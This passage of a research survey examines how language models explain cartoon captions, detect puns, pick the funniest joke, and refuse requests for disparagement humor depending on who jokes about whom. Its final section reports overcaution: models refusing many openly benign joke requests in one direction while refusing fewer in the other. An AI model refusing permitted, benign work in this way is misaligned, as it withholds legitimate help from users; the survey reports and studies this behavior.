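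Judges preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of comparisons. When they unanimously preferred the human one, GPT-4 had usually misunderstood the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 had apparently worked out that the joke treats a primitive dwelling as modern, but it thought that dwelling was the hole rather than the cave.

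Later models have done much better from images alone. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, matched 83.3% of captions correctly. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported 82.3% for GPT-4o and 61.8% for the best of ten models with downloadable weights. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, which may have closed the gap with the human score.

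The 94% human score came from three people, two of whom had helped create the benchmark and a third who was familiar with the project. When Vural and colleagues tested 21 non-experts, they averaged 53%, while one experienced caption writer got everything right. So o3 did far better than the average non-expert but worse than the expert. Vural and colleagues conclude that the task takes long familiarity with this style of humor. The non-experts presumably knew everyday social norms, so a low score is weak evidence that a model doesn't know them.

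Explanations are harder to score. *BOTTLEHUMOR* (Hwang, West and Shwartz, 2025) splits each one into single claims and uses a model to compare them with a human explanation. For *New Yorker* cartoons, about 75% of GPT-4o's claims were supported by the human explanation or a description of the picture, but GPT-4o covered only 42% of the human's claims.

Hwang and colleagues then had GPT-4o list relevant background first, including commonsense knowledge and social norms. Coverage rose to 48%, but revising the explanation without such a list had already raised it to 46%. One cartoon shows a decorated officer who says he was stationed at CVS, a pharmacy chain, during the war on drugs. CVS is notorious for its long receipts, and the list helped GPT-4o notice that he wears one like a medal. The fact about receipts isn't a social norm, and the study doesn't show how much the norms in the lists contributed.

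### A checklist for each joke

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* uses a checklist instead of a choice between two explanations. Its benchmark, HumorBench, has about 300 cartoons with captions, each with one to three "elements", short statements that any correct explanation must include. Each element covers a single idea and leaves out opinions about how good the joke is. In one cartoon, a politician giving a speech to animals in a forest says, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The two elements are that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and that "weasel" here means both the animal and the insult.

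The researchers began with 655 elements and looked for vague ones. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain the jokes, and an automatic grader judged each explanation ten times. If the grader's verdicts on an element were too inconsistent, the researchers rewrote or dropped it, which left 499 elements. A former chief cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* checked 30 at random and found all of them fair.

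In the test, a model gets a written description of the cartoon and has to explain the joke in under 200 words. GPT-4o then decides whether the explanation explicitly covers each element. On 300 explanations that human experts had also judged, GPT-4o agreed with them 92% of the time. It accepted 14.8% of the explanations that the experts rejected, and rejected 6.5% of those that the experts accepted.

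The paper concludes that the grader is lenient and that the scores are therefore upper bounds. This is true only of weaker models. If a model really covers a share p of the elements, its expected score is

0.935p + 0.148(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is above about 0.7. A strong model writes few bad explanations for the grader to pass by mistake and many good ones for it to fail by mistake. At these error rates, o3's score of 87.5% would mean that it really covered about 92%.

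| Model | All elements | 100 hardest elements |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.5% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 80% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |

The researchers classed elements as hardest if the tested models missed them most often, so low scores on them are partly a result of that selection. The leaderboard on the *HumorBench* website (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) dates from July 2025, and the models in the table are no longer among the strongest.

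Models that reason step by step before answering generally did better. DeepSeek-R1, which is DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning, scored almost eight points higher than V3. The related model R1-Zero did nearly as well as R1, although its reasoning training used only problems in science, mathematics and similar subjects. HumorBench scores also rose with scores on other tests of reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.74 with GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.65 with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Leaving out OpenAI's o-series models raised the ARC-AGI correlation to 0.94, but its significance level implies that only about six models remained.

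Practice at mathematics does not teach a model that people call politicians weasels. If that practice improved R1-Zero's explanations, V3 probably had the information already, and R1-Zero was better at connecting it with the caption. A model that misses a joke about a norm may likewise have learned the norm but failed to connect it with the joke, much as the stroke patients did with the neighbor who wanted Smith's golf clubs.

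More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved with a small reasoning budget and got worse with a larger one. Liang and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The reasoning version was better at detecting dark humor in memes (66.4% against 49.4%) but worse at matching *New Yorker* captions (46.5% against 50.9%). They suggest that reasoning helps when a task calls for social judgment, but one pair of small models is weak evidence for that.

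### Puns that no longer work

Every caption in HumorBench is a real joke, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognize when there is no joke to explain. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) tested this ability with puns on seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models distinguished puns from ordinary sentences in existing collections with an average accuracy above 83%.

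Many puns in those collections follow a stock pattern, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." In one test set, 173 sentences followed one of six such patterns, and 171 of them were puns. A program could get nearly all of these right by recognizing the pattern, without working out the wordplay.

Zangari and Marcuzzo therefore built PunnyPattern, a set of 1,200 sentences that all follow the six patterns, though only half are puns. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" stops being a pun when "a joke" is replaced with "chaotic." Average accuracy fell by about 15%, mostly because the models labeled non-puns as puns. The share of GPT-4o's pun labels that were correct fell from 98% on the older collection to 80% on PunnyPattern.

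A second set, PunBreak, takes 200 working puns and ruins each of them in four ways. One of the originals is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on". The altered versions replace the last word:

- with a word of similar meaning: "Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern."
- with a word that means the same as "drag on": "Long fairy tales have a tendency to prolong."
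- with something that sounds similar: "Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone."
- with a random word: "Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick."

Here accuracy fell by about 50%. GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected 59% of the sentences like the one with "prolong" but only 33% of those like the one with "brag gone". The models rejected at least about 80% of the random sentences used as a control, so they weren't simply calling everything a pun.

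The models also had to name the two words behind each pun, here "dragon" and "drag on". GPT-4o named about 1.5 of the two on average, and Mistral 3, the weakest model, named about 0.8 on puns from the newer collections. Only three of the seven models named more than 70% of the words correctly. Missing a pun counted as naming neither word, so these figures include failures to spot a pun as well as failures to explain it.

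Five native English speakers then reviewed 80 wrong answers on PunBreak from each of the three best models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the sentence didn't support a meaning that GPT-4o claimed it had. In 50, GPT-4o paired two words that didn't look or sound similar enough. Only 9 answers gave a word a meaning that it doesn't have, so GPT-4o mostly got word meanings right but claimed double meanings that didn't exist.

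Some of these errors may come from the labels. Someone who hears "drag on" in "a tendency to brag gone" could reasonably call it a pun, though a terrible one. Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that language experts haven't comprehensively checked the new sentences and that some may be accidental puns. As with the altered stories about false beliefs, the results need scores from people for comparison. It is harder to attribute the mistake with "wyvern" to the labels, because the word sounds nothing like "drag on".

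These results can't show whether current models still fail. PunBreak is public, so anyone can test current models on it, but they might now score well because they were trained on its sentences.

### Shortcut or partial understanding

Zangari and Marcuzzo conclude that the models rely too much on similarity to familiar puns. The evidence for this is good in pun detection, where the models err on sentences that look like puns but lack the wordplay. But the researchers also suspect that the models sometimes repair the pun. Given "wyvern" in place of "dragon", a model might recover "dragon" and answer as if the sentence contained it, much as people read past a typo. That answer is wrong, but a model could hardly give it without some information about how the original pun works.

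The HumorBench scores are harder to explain by shortcuts of this kind. As Loakman and colleagues argue, a model can get a yes-or-no answer right by luck but will almost never produce a coherent explanation of a joke that way. In one HumorBench cartoon, a shark with a person standing on its back asks another shark, "How about some help carrying the groceries?" A model couldn't work out that the person is the groceries just from knowing what *New Yorker* captions usually sound like.

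Memorization is a more serious worry. Many of the captions come from public datasets, and Hessel and colleagues have published 651 explanations. Vural and colleagues note that OpenAI also has an agreement with the magazine's publisher to display its content, though this doesn't mean OpenAI trained models on the captions.

An experiment with unpublished puns could distinguish partial understanding from pattern matching. A researcher would break each pun as in PunBreak, then ask the model whether the sentence works as written and, if not, which word would make it work. A model that only recognizes the pattern should accept the broken pun and fail to repair it. A model with partial understanding might also accept it at first, but should be able to supply the missing word when told that the pun fails. It couldn't do this from memory because the original pun is unpublished.

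Another version would replace the wordplay instead of destroying it, as in "Long stories about bees have a tendency to drone on." A model that still talks about dragons is reciting an explanation, while one that talks about male bees and dull speakers has followed the change. Results may differ between jokes, since a model may work out some and remember others.

### Which captions involve a norm

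Even a model that understands puns may know little about how people should behave. Loakman and colleagues give examples of four kinds of joke, which rely respectively on words with two meanings, similar sounds, social ideas and specialized knowledge. Only the social example, about an absent father who, unlike a boomerang, doesn't come back, depends on what people owe each other.

HumorBench has no separate score for norms. It used a model to label the elements, of which 24% involved wordplay, 19% a cultural reference and 26% something toxic or shocking. Most elements fit none of these categories, and some fit more than one. Jokes about taboos would mostly fall under "toxic or shocking", but a joke about etiquette, such as one about a guest who won't go home, would probably fall outside all three. The proportions were roughly the same among the hardest elements, so no category was much harder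 than the rest.

The paper describes several of the hard captions in full, so it is possible to sort those by what the explanation has to mention.

| Caption | What the explanation must mention | Models that mentioned it | Does it involve a norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor takes the pulse of a giant hand: "your cholesterol is through the roof" | "Through the roof" has two meanings | 20% | No |
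| A giant face looms over a rooftop: "How much did you spend at Macy's this year?" | The giant is a balloon from the Macy's parade | 40% | No |
| A man sits on a huge egg: "I don't know how to tell him it's not his." | Humans don't lay eggs | 27% | No |
| A woman sits in bed beside a snow globe: "I think the Manhattan skyline is getting suspicious." | She is cheating on another snow globe | 17% | Yes, fidelity |
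| An elf sits at a laptop: "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." | Santa is a boss making an advance on an employee | 0% | Yes, how bosses treat staff |

The two captions that involve norms have the lowest figures, but the researchers picked these examples to illustrate failures, and five captions are far too few to show that jokes about norms are harder.

The caption about the egg depends on a norm that the checklist ignores. It is funny partly because telling a man that a child isn't his is delicate, and the speaker is worrying about tact when the real problem is biology. A model could pass by mentioning that humans don't lay eggs, without saying anything about tact, and it could fail despite explaining the awkwardness perfectly. Because a caption can depend on a norm that its element leaves out, researchers measuring what a model knows about norms have to sort the elements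 by whether they mention one.

### A message from Santa

The caption about Santa is a better test because it involves a breach of a social norm. Three elves sit at a long table with laptops. The middle one looks upset, and the other two look toward that elf. A correct explanation would say that Santa employs the elf, that "beyond jolly" is a euphemism for a sexual or romantic advance, and that a boss shouldn't make advances on someone whose job depends on him. Neither the caption nor the question mentions this rule, so the model would have had to supply it.

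Wrong explanations can fail in different ways, as these invented ones show:

- "Santa's message is so cheerful that it overwhelms the elf." This takes "beyond jolly" literally and finds no breach at all, which leaves the elf's distress hard to understand.
- "Santa has written a furious message about missed deadlines." This finds a boss behaving badly, but misses the hint about what he did.
- "Santa has sent the elf a dirty joke." This finds the taboo but not the difference in rank, and would fit equally well if another elf had sent the message.

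A model that gave any of these answers might know the rule but have missed the hint. Tuning could also have made it reluctant to give Santa a sexual motive, though HumorBench can't distinguish reluctance from a missed hint. Or the element may be too narrow, since some readers might think Santa was drunk when he wrote the message. It is hard to say how bad a score of zero is without knowing how many people mention an advance.

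Changing the sender would show whether a model that gives the right explanation is using the rule. Suppose the elf says, "It's from my husband, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." The message may be just as racy, but no boss is abusing his position, and the joke is now about opening it in front of coworkers. A model that uses the rule should no longer mention employers. If it still describes harassment, its explanation was probably based on the phrase "beyond jolly" and the elf's upset face.

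The checklist also leaves out why the breach is funny and not just unpleasant. Santa and his elves don't exist, and the lapse is absurd in someone famous for his kindness to children. Researchers could add this to the checklist. They could also add harm to the joke, as in the stories about Leo's wedding presents, by having Santa fire the elf when she complains.

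## Choosing the funniest line: whose sense of humor models match

In many humor benchmarks, a model picks the funniest of several lines and is scored on how often it agrees with people. The score depends on both comprehension and taste, so a low score doesn't show that the model missed the jokes. When a model scores high, its choices match the taste of the particular audience that supplied the answers, including its sense of what is harmless.

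### Ten cards and one player

Fettach and colleagues took their answers from an online version of *Cards Against Humanity*. In an invented example, the prompt is "Grandma left her entire estate to ____" and the ten cards include "an infected toe", "the Senate" and "a very good ladder". The researchers dropped rounds that players finished in under 10 seconds or over 120, then sampled 4,947 of the rest. Five models from late 2025 and earlier (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) played each round twice, with the cards in a new random order each time. The researchers told the models that it was just a game, so profanity and political incorrectness were okay.

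The models picked the player's card in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. Claude did best, and DeepSeek and GPT did worst. A program that ignored the prompt and always picked the card with the best record among other players scored 19.1%. A more elaborate program that also used the prompt scored 19.8%. Both programs had learned from 84,110 other rounds and the models had seen no examples, so the comparison is a little unfair to the models.

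Pairs of models agreed with each other in 21% to 45% of rounds, far more often than they agreed with the players. Fettach and colleagues suggest that the models have partly converged on a sense of humor that differs from people's.

The agreement figures alone are weak evidence for that. Suppose 100 people played the same round, 20 picked the most popular card, and the rest split among the other nine. Two models that always picked the most popular card would always agree with each other but match a randomly chosen player only 20% of the time. So even models that predicted the players' average taste perfectly would show this pattern. The better evidence is that the popularity program beat all five models, and that the models chose different kinds of cards from the players.

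It is also hard to say how low 18% is. The logs record one player per round, so nobody knows how often two people would pick the same card. Suppose a model gets the joke in a share u of rounds and then agrees with the player as often as another person would, a share a of the time. In the other rounds it guesses. It would match the player in a share

m = ua + 0.1(1 − u)

of rounds. If two people agree 40% of the time, a score of 18% means that the model gets about a quarter of the rounds. If they agree 25% of the time, it gets about half, and if they agree 18% of the time, it gets all of them.

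A model that matches players poorly on average could still closely match some group of them. Fettach and colleagues checked this for 824 players, some of whom had reported their gender, race, politics and other details. They found no clear differences between groups, but they had too few players to detect small ones.

### Choosing without reading the prompt

The order of the cards affected every model's choices. To measure this, the researchers compared the number of times a model picked each position, O, with the number expected if position didn't matter, E:

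χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

summed over the ten positions. With ten positions, a value above about 17 is unlikely to be chance. Gemini had the lowest, at 282, and DeepSeek the highest, at 1,851, mostly because it favored the third card. Grok favored the last card. These values are large partly because each model made over 9,000 choices. They imply that Gemini picked a typical position about 2 percentage points more or less often than the expected 10%, and DeepSeek about 4 points.

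The models also favored certain topics. Another language model labeled each card with one or more of 15 topics, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

| Topic of the chosen card | Players | GPT-5.2 | The other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily functions and gross-out humor | 21% | 24% | 31–40% |
| Sex | 24% | 15% | 29–38% |
| Politics and society | 14% | 6–8% | 6–8% |
| Identity (race, gender, disability and so on) | 10% | 3–5% | 3–5% |

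To find out how much position and topic explained together, Fettach and colleagues built a surrogate, a simple statistical model that tries to predict another model's choices. It gives each card a score, which is the sum of a weight for its position and weights for its topics. The probability that the model picks card k is then

P(k) = exp(score of k) / Σ exp(score of each card).

For example, if one card scores 1.5 and the other nine score 0, the first has a probability of 4.48/13.48, or 33%. The surrogate doesn't take the prompt as input, so it would give "an infected toe" the same score whether the prompt was about who inherits Grandma's estate or what she brings to a potluck.

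On rounds it hadn't learned from, the surrogate predicted 36% of Grok's choices, 35% of DeepSeek's, 34% of Gemini's, 24% of Claude's and 17% of GPT's. A predictor is unlikely to match a model's choices much more often than the model repeats them, and Grok picked the same card on both tries only 63% of the time. So the surrogate reached more than half of its likely maximum accuracy for Grok while ignoring half of the joke. GPT repeated its choice 50% of the time, so position and topic explain much less of its behavior.

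Adding the prompt improved predictions of players' choices by less than a percentage point, which suggests that players, like models, often pick a card because it is funny on its own. Matching players on such a card is poor evidence that a model understood how the card completes the prompt.

### Have the models learned a taboo?

All five models picked cards about politics and identity less often than players did, and less often than they would have by choosing at random. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety tuning may be the cause. If so, the choices would show that the models have learned a norm against joking about people's race or disability.

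The avoidance of identity cards could also be a side effect of other preferences. A model can pick only one card, so the four models that strongly favored gross-out cards had fewer picks left for everything else. But GPT doesn't fit this explanation. It picked sexual cards much less often than players did and bodily ones only slightly more often, yet it also avoided identity cards. Its extra picks went to miscellaneous objects, such as a very good ladder.

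The models seem to avoid jokes that could insult a group, as one would expect developers to encourage, rather than taboo subjects in general. Four of the models picked cards about sex and bodily fluids more often than the players did, even though people avoid mentioning those subjects in polite company too. The politics label doesn't fit this explanation well, because it covers everything from government to "cultural commentary", much of which insults nobody.

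Gemini gave no usable answer in 280 of its 9,894 attempts, probably because its content filters blocked them, and the researchers excluded those attempts for all five models. The excluded rounds may have contained some of the most offensive cards, in which case the published figures understate how much Gemini avoided such cards.

These results don't show whether tuning caused the avoidance, because the researchers tested no base models. They also don't show that the models used a norm. A model might reject a card because it detects that the card mocks disabled people, or tuning might have made certain words less likely to appear in its answers. It would help to ask the same model which card most players would pick and whom each card might offend. If it correctly predicted when players would pick identity cards but didn't pick those cards itself, its choices would reflect a restriction rather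 than an inability to predict what players find funny.

### What a few thousand examples can teach

Unlike the card game, *The New Yorker*'s caption contest has many ratings for each joke. Readers mark captions as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues published a collection of about 250 million such ratings. In a common test, a model must choose the funnier of two captions, one that readers ranked in the top ten and one they ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th. The best models in that early work, including versions of GPT-4, were right only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

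Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tried to separate the causes of that low score. They found errors in 23.5% of the written descriptions used in place of the cartoons, and correcting them raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of both captions by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised accuracy further to 76%, while adding GPT-4o's own explanations instead lowered it from 73% to 71%.

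Some prompts also told the models whose taste to imitate. With the best of nine personas, a female lawyer, GPT-4o scored 76.5% on 200 pairs, six pairs better than its 73.5% without a persona. Telling it to be Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, made no difference. Mankoff himself scored 85%. On the full test set, GPT-4o with the best persona and the good explanations was right 67.3% of the time.

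Training on the crowd's choices worked much better. The researchers gave GPT-4o 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests, with the winner marked, and tested it on 100 other contests. Its accuracy rose to 82.4%, while five human experts averaged 78%. On closer pairs, with one caption ranked 30th to 39th and the other 300th to 309th, the model's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.2%, while the experts averaged 61.6%. Each expert judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so the model's lead could be due to chance.

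An expert judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the humor, and GPT-4o had those explanations both before and after its training. The training probably taught it which jokes this audience likes. A poor score at picking the funnier caption is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the captions.

Some of what Zhou and colleagues' trained model gained may have been superficial. In *Oogiri-Master*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) studied oogiri, a Japanese game in which people give witty answers to a prompt. The top answers averaged 14 characters, and the answers without votes averaged 16. A program could exploit that difference without understanding the jokes. Zhou and colleagues didn't test their model on another audience, so it's unclear how much of what it learned was specific to *New Yorker* readers.

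### Training a model on incongruity and resolution

Vural and colleagues tried to teach a model the reasoning behind a joke as well as how to choose the funniest line. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images and has downloadable weights, in three stages. The first two take their names from incongruity-resolution theory.

1. In incongruity modeling, the model continued its ordinary training in predicting text, on material such as guides to caption writing, editors' analyses and discussions among people who enter the contest.
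2. In resolution modeling, it learned to imitate worked solutions that describe the scene, identify what is odd about it and check which caption makes sense of the oddity. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these from human descriptions of the cartoons, and GPT-4o rephrased them.
3. In preference alignment, the model practiced choosing captions and received rewards for its answers.

In one worked solution for the second stage, a giant amoeba occupies an airplane seat, and the right caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The solution explains that the caption applies the airline's seat policy to a germ. Such training can present the relevant norm alongside the joke, so if the model later mentions a norm in an explanation, that is weaker evidence that it had learned the norm from ordinary text and knew when to apply it.

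The reward in the third stage was

R = λₐRₐ + λ_f R_f + 1[Rₐ = 1](λₚRₚ + λₛRₛ).

Rₐ rewards choosing the right caption, R_f following the required format, Rₚ reasoning about what is really in the picture, and Rₛ style. The λs are weights, and the term in square brackets is 1 when the choice is right and 0 otherwise, so a wrong choice gets no reward for good reasoning. The model writes several answers about the same cartoon, and training makes the better ones more probable. Training scales the change for each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers get 2 points and the others get none, this factor is +1 for the good answers and −1 for the bad ones.

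The table gives the share of correct choices for the largest version, which has 72 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters.

| | Standard pairs | Top 10 against 1000–1009 | 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B model before training | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| 72B model after training | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Non-experts | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
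| One expert | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The trained model beat o3 and the average of 21 non-experts on the standard pairs, but it did no better than guessing on the closest pairs.

Preference alignment seems to have contributed more to the improvement than resolution modeling, which Vural and colleagues call the main source. On the smallest version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, preference alignment alone raised accuracy on standard pairs from 55.1% to 59.0%, while resolution modeling alone raised it to 56.9% and incongruity modeling alone lowered it to 51.7%. All three together raised it to 64.4%, so the stages do seem to help each other. The smallest version also improved on a different set of visual jokes without any training on them, from 43% to 75% on one task and from 29% to 63% on another. Those tasks test understanding of what a pair of drawings means, so the training probably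 improved comprehension as well as teaching the model the crowd's taste.

The expert's scores show that someone can get the jokes and still often disagree with the crowd about which is funnier. This person got every standard pair right but agreed with the crowd on only 40% of the closest pairs. Vural and colleagues explain that experts value originality and craft, while crowds favor captions that more people can enjoy. Another expert might agree with the crowd more often, since the five experts in Zhou and colleagues' study averaged well above 50% on similar pairs.

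### Modeling the listener

A 2026 joke-writing contest depended on audiences more directly, because people chose the winners. It was part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, and *MWAHAHA* (2025) sets out its rules. In the main task, each joke had to either include two given words that rarely occur together or relate to a given headline, so that programs couldn't simply copy old jokes. Judges saw two programs' jokes side by side and chose the funnier one. According to MWAHAHA's *Results*, the judges were internet volunteers and paid annotators.

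Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe an entry that ranked first in English. They argue that language models can now write plenty of passable jokes, and that the hard part is picking the one a particular audience will like. Their program generated 50 candidates for each task and used a model of the listener's preferences to choose among them.

To build that model, they had a language model describe the differences between jokes that people had already compared, then reduced the descriptions to 17 features, such as a clear punchline, self-deprecation and dark humor. For each new pair of jokes, a language model judged which one had more of each feature, and a simple formula used those judgments to predict the winner.

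The researchers fitted this model separately to three audiences: Reddit users, paid raters and visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people compare machine-written jokes. They then tested each version on all three.

| Fitted to | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

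The version fitted to Reddit predicted Reddit's choices well but was barely better than a coin toss for the other two audiences. Differences in taste may not explain the whole drop, because the audiences also judged different jokes and Reddit votes depend partly on how many people happen to see a post. Asking a language model directly which joke was better matched the audiences' choices 41%, 32% and 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss for all three.

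The ranking is weak evidence that modeling the listener helped. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report that their baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every task. Programs shared a rank when the votes were too close to separate them. In *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), a forum thread, Castro told one team that it was first along with eight other systems. Tikhonov and Ivanov had also hoped to learn the taste of the contest's judges from a trial round, but couldn't, so they used visitors to Humor Arena as a stand-in.

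### Whose norms a match would show

Averaging over an audience can hide differences in taste within it. In *個別選好の異質性を考慮した大喜利ユーモア選好要因の分析*, a Japanese paper on oogiri fans, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2026) sorted 276 frequent voters into seven groups by the answers they had voted for. For each group, the researchers estimated how much features such as wordplay, slang and length helped an answer win. They did the same for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had picked the funniest of about 16 answers to each of 897 prompts.

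The models' weights correlated negatively with those of the voters as a whole (−0.22 to −0.36), but positively with those of one group of 25 people (0.39 to 0.57). The models resembled each other more than they resembled any group (0.74 to 0.86). These results don't establish that the models share the taste of those 25 people, because the boundaries between groups were very blurry, and with seven groups to choose from, one is likely to look fairly similar by chance. Even a close match would be weak evidence about norms, since most of the features concern style, such as how an answer ends.

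Personas had more effect here than on GPT-4o's caption choices. Telling Gemini to be a 45-year-old woman raised its correlation with the group of 25 from 0.39 to 0.63. But telling it to be a 65-year-old man raised the correlation almost as much, to 0.60, so the details of the persona may not have mattered much.

In the earlier oogiri study, Murakami and colleagues had GPT-5 rate answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including one more closely related to norms, whether the answer contained a benign violation. Answers with many votes averaged 4.73 on this quality, and answers with none averaged 4.49. Benign violation theory predicts a difference in this direction, but GPT-5 rated nearly every answer highly, including those that nobody voted for. The ratings also depend on GPT-5's judgment of what is harmless, which may differ from the voters' judgment.

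What counts as harmless varies with the audience, and each benchmark uses a particular one. The card players are mostly Western and chose to play a game marketed as tasteless. A model that matched their choices on cards about disability would have learned what those players accept as a joke among themselves. It might still misjudge what people accept at an office party, where many of the same players would object to the same card. A model that avoids the card may understand office norms well but wrongly apply them to the game. Since models underestimate how much norms vary between societies, they may also underestimate how much they vary between audiences.

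Predicting which jokes people will disagree about would test norm knowledge better than predicting the winner. In an earlier contest organized by Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021), twenty people aged 18 to 70 rated each of 10,000 short texts. The competing programs were good at identifying jokes but had more trouble predicting which ones would divide the raters. Those programs are very old by current standards, and the task didn't cover why people disagreed.

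To test a model's grasp of norms, a researcher could have it predict what share of churchgoing students and of other students were amused by the church that raffled off a Hummer, then explain the gap. The model's own taste wouldn't matter. The test would also need jokes that divide audiences for reasons unrelated to norms, such as a joke about cricket told to British and American listeners. A model that attributes every difference in laughter to a norm would wrongly explain the Americans' silence as disapproval.

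## Who may joke about whom: refusals, intentions and harm

Guests at a dinner party will probably laugh more easily at a joke about how badly blind people cook if the man telling it is blind himself. Jokes like this are disparagement humor, which belittles a person or group. They are useful for testing the "benign" half of benign violation theory because a researcher can change who tells the joke, whom it is about or who hears it without changing the wording. The joke breaks the same rule each time, but it may no longer seem harmless. According to the theory, this depends on factors such as psychological distance and commitment to the rule.

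### What people accept from whom

In *It's Only Funny If We Say It*, Thai, Borgella and Sanchez report three studies of how people react to jokes about social groups. In the first, participants saw a mock Facebook profile of a gay or a straight man who had posted a joke about gay people. In the second, an Asian, Black or White man had posted a joke about Asian people. Both times, participants found the joke funnier, less offensive and more acceptable when the man belonged to the group he was mocking. In the third, the researchers asked participants directly how acceptable it was for various groups to make such jokes, and the answers followed the same pattern. Two of the researchers suggest in The Conversation that audiences assume kinder intentions when people joke about their own group. They add that people may allow such jokes whatever the motive.

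Another norm distinguishes mocking people with less power, known as punching down, from mocking people with more, known as punching up. Betz and DiDonato (2024), in *Downward-punching disparagement humor harms interpersonal impressions and trust*, tested a sexist joke on 161 people and a joke about a boss and an employee on 331. In both studies, jokers who punched down seemed less competent, lower in status and less trustworthy than those who punched up. In a student project, Jones used "starter packs", memes that sum up a type of person in a few stereotyped items. Participants found them more offensive and less funny when someone from a historically dominant group was mocking an oppressed group.

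Not everyone holds this second norm. Baltiansky, Craig and Jost (2021), in *At whose expense?*, played 37 recordings of comedians to 179 Americans. Those more inclined to defend the existing social order found jokes about low-status groups funnier than the others did. Those more inclined to challenge it sometimes found jokes about high-status groups funnier. Baltiansky and colleagues argue that each side finds different breaches benign. So a model that always judges jokes about the rich more leniently would match a common norm that many people reject.

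### When the speaker and target trade places

Kim and colleagues tested models with 33 identities in ten categories, including race, religion, disability, wealth and profession. They wrote 80 requests for jokes, half openly benign and half openly malicious, and filled each one in with a speaker and a target from the same category. One request was for a one-liner from a skinny person mocking a fat person's appearance, and the swapped version had the fat person mocking the skinny person's. GPT-4o labeled which replies were refusals, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 97% of a sample of 1,540.

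If RR(A→B) is the share of requests that a model refuses when A jokes about B, the asymmetric refusal rate is

ARR = |RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|.

The table gives this gap, in percentage points, for six pairs. In each row, the models refused the request described more often than its reverse.

| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
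| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied about physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Male about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Skinny about fat | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |

In the largest gap, Claude refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy person was joking about a poor one than the other way round. All five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

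On average, the four models other than Grok refused 71% of requests for an American's joke about Chinese people and 41% of requests for a Chinese person's joke about Americans. Kim and colleagues recommend, roughly, that models refuse every malicious request and fulfill every benign one, which would mean refusing 50% in both directions. By that standard, the 30-point gap arose because the models were too strict in one direction and too lenient in the other. Given their refusal rates, they must have refused at least 42% of the benign requests for jokes about Chinese people and fulfilled at least 18% of the malicious requests for jokes about Americans.

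With Grok included, the average gap falls to 24.2 points, so Grok's own gap must have been close to zero. Most of its other gaps were small too, apart from those for race and physical disability. Kim and colleagues included Grok because its developer trained it with less censorship. But small gaps alone don't show that a model judges both directions equally acceptable, because a model that writes nearly every joke requested can't have a large gap.

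GPT-4o also refused differently depending on who was joking about whom. When it refused to write a White person's joke about Black people, 62.7% of its refusals were flat. When it refused to write a Black person's joke about White people, only 25% were flat, and it often wrote a different joke instead.

### Speaker or target?

Kim and colleagues summarize these results by saying that models refuse jokes from privileged speakers more often. But swapping the two identities changes the target as well as the speaker. To separate them, the researchers also made each request without naming a speaker. Their second measure, the speaker effect, is

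SE(A→B) = RR(A→B) − RR(B),

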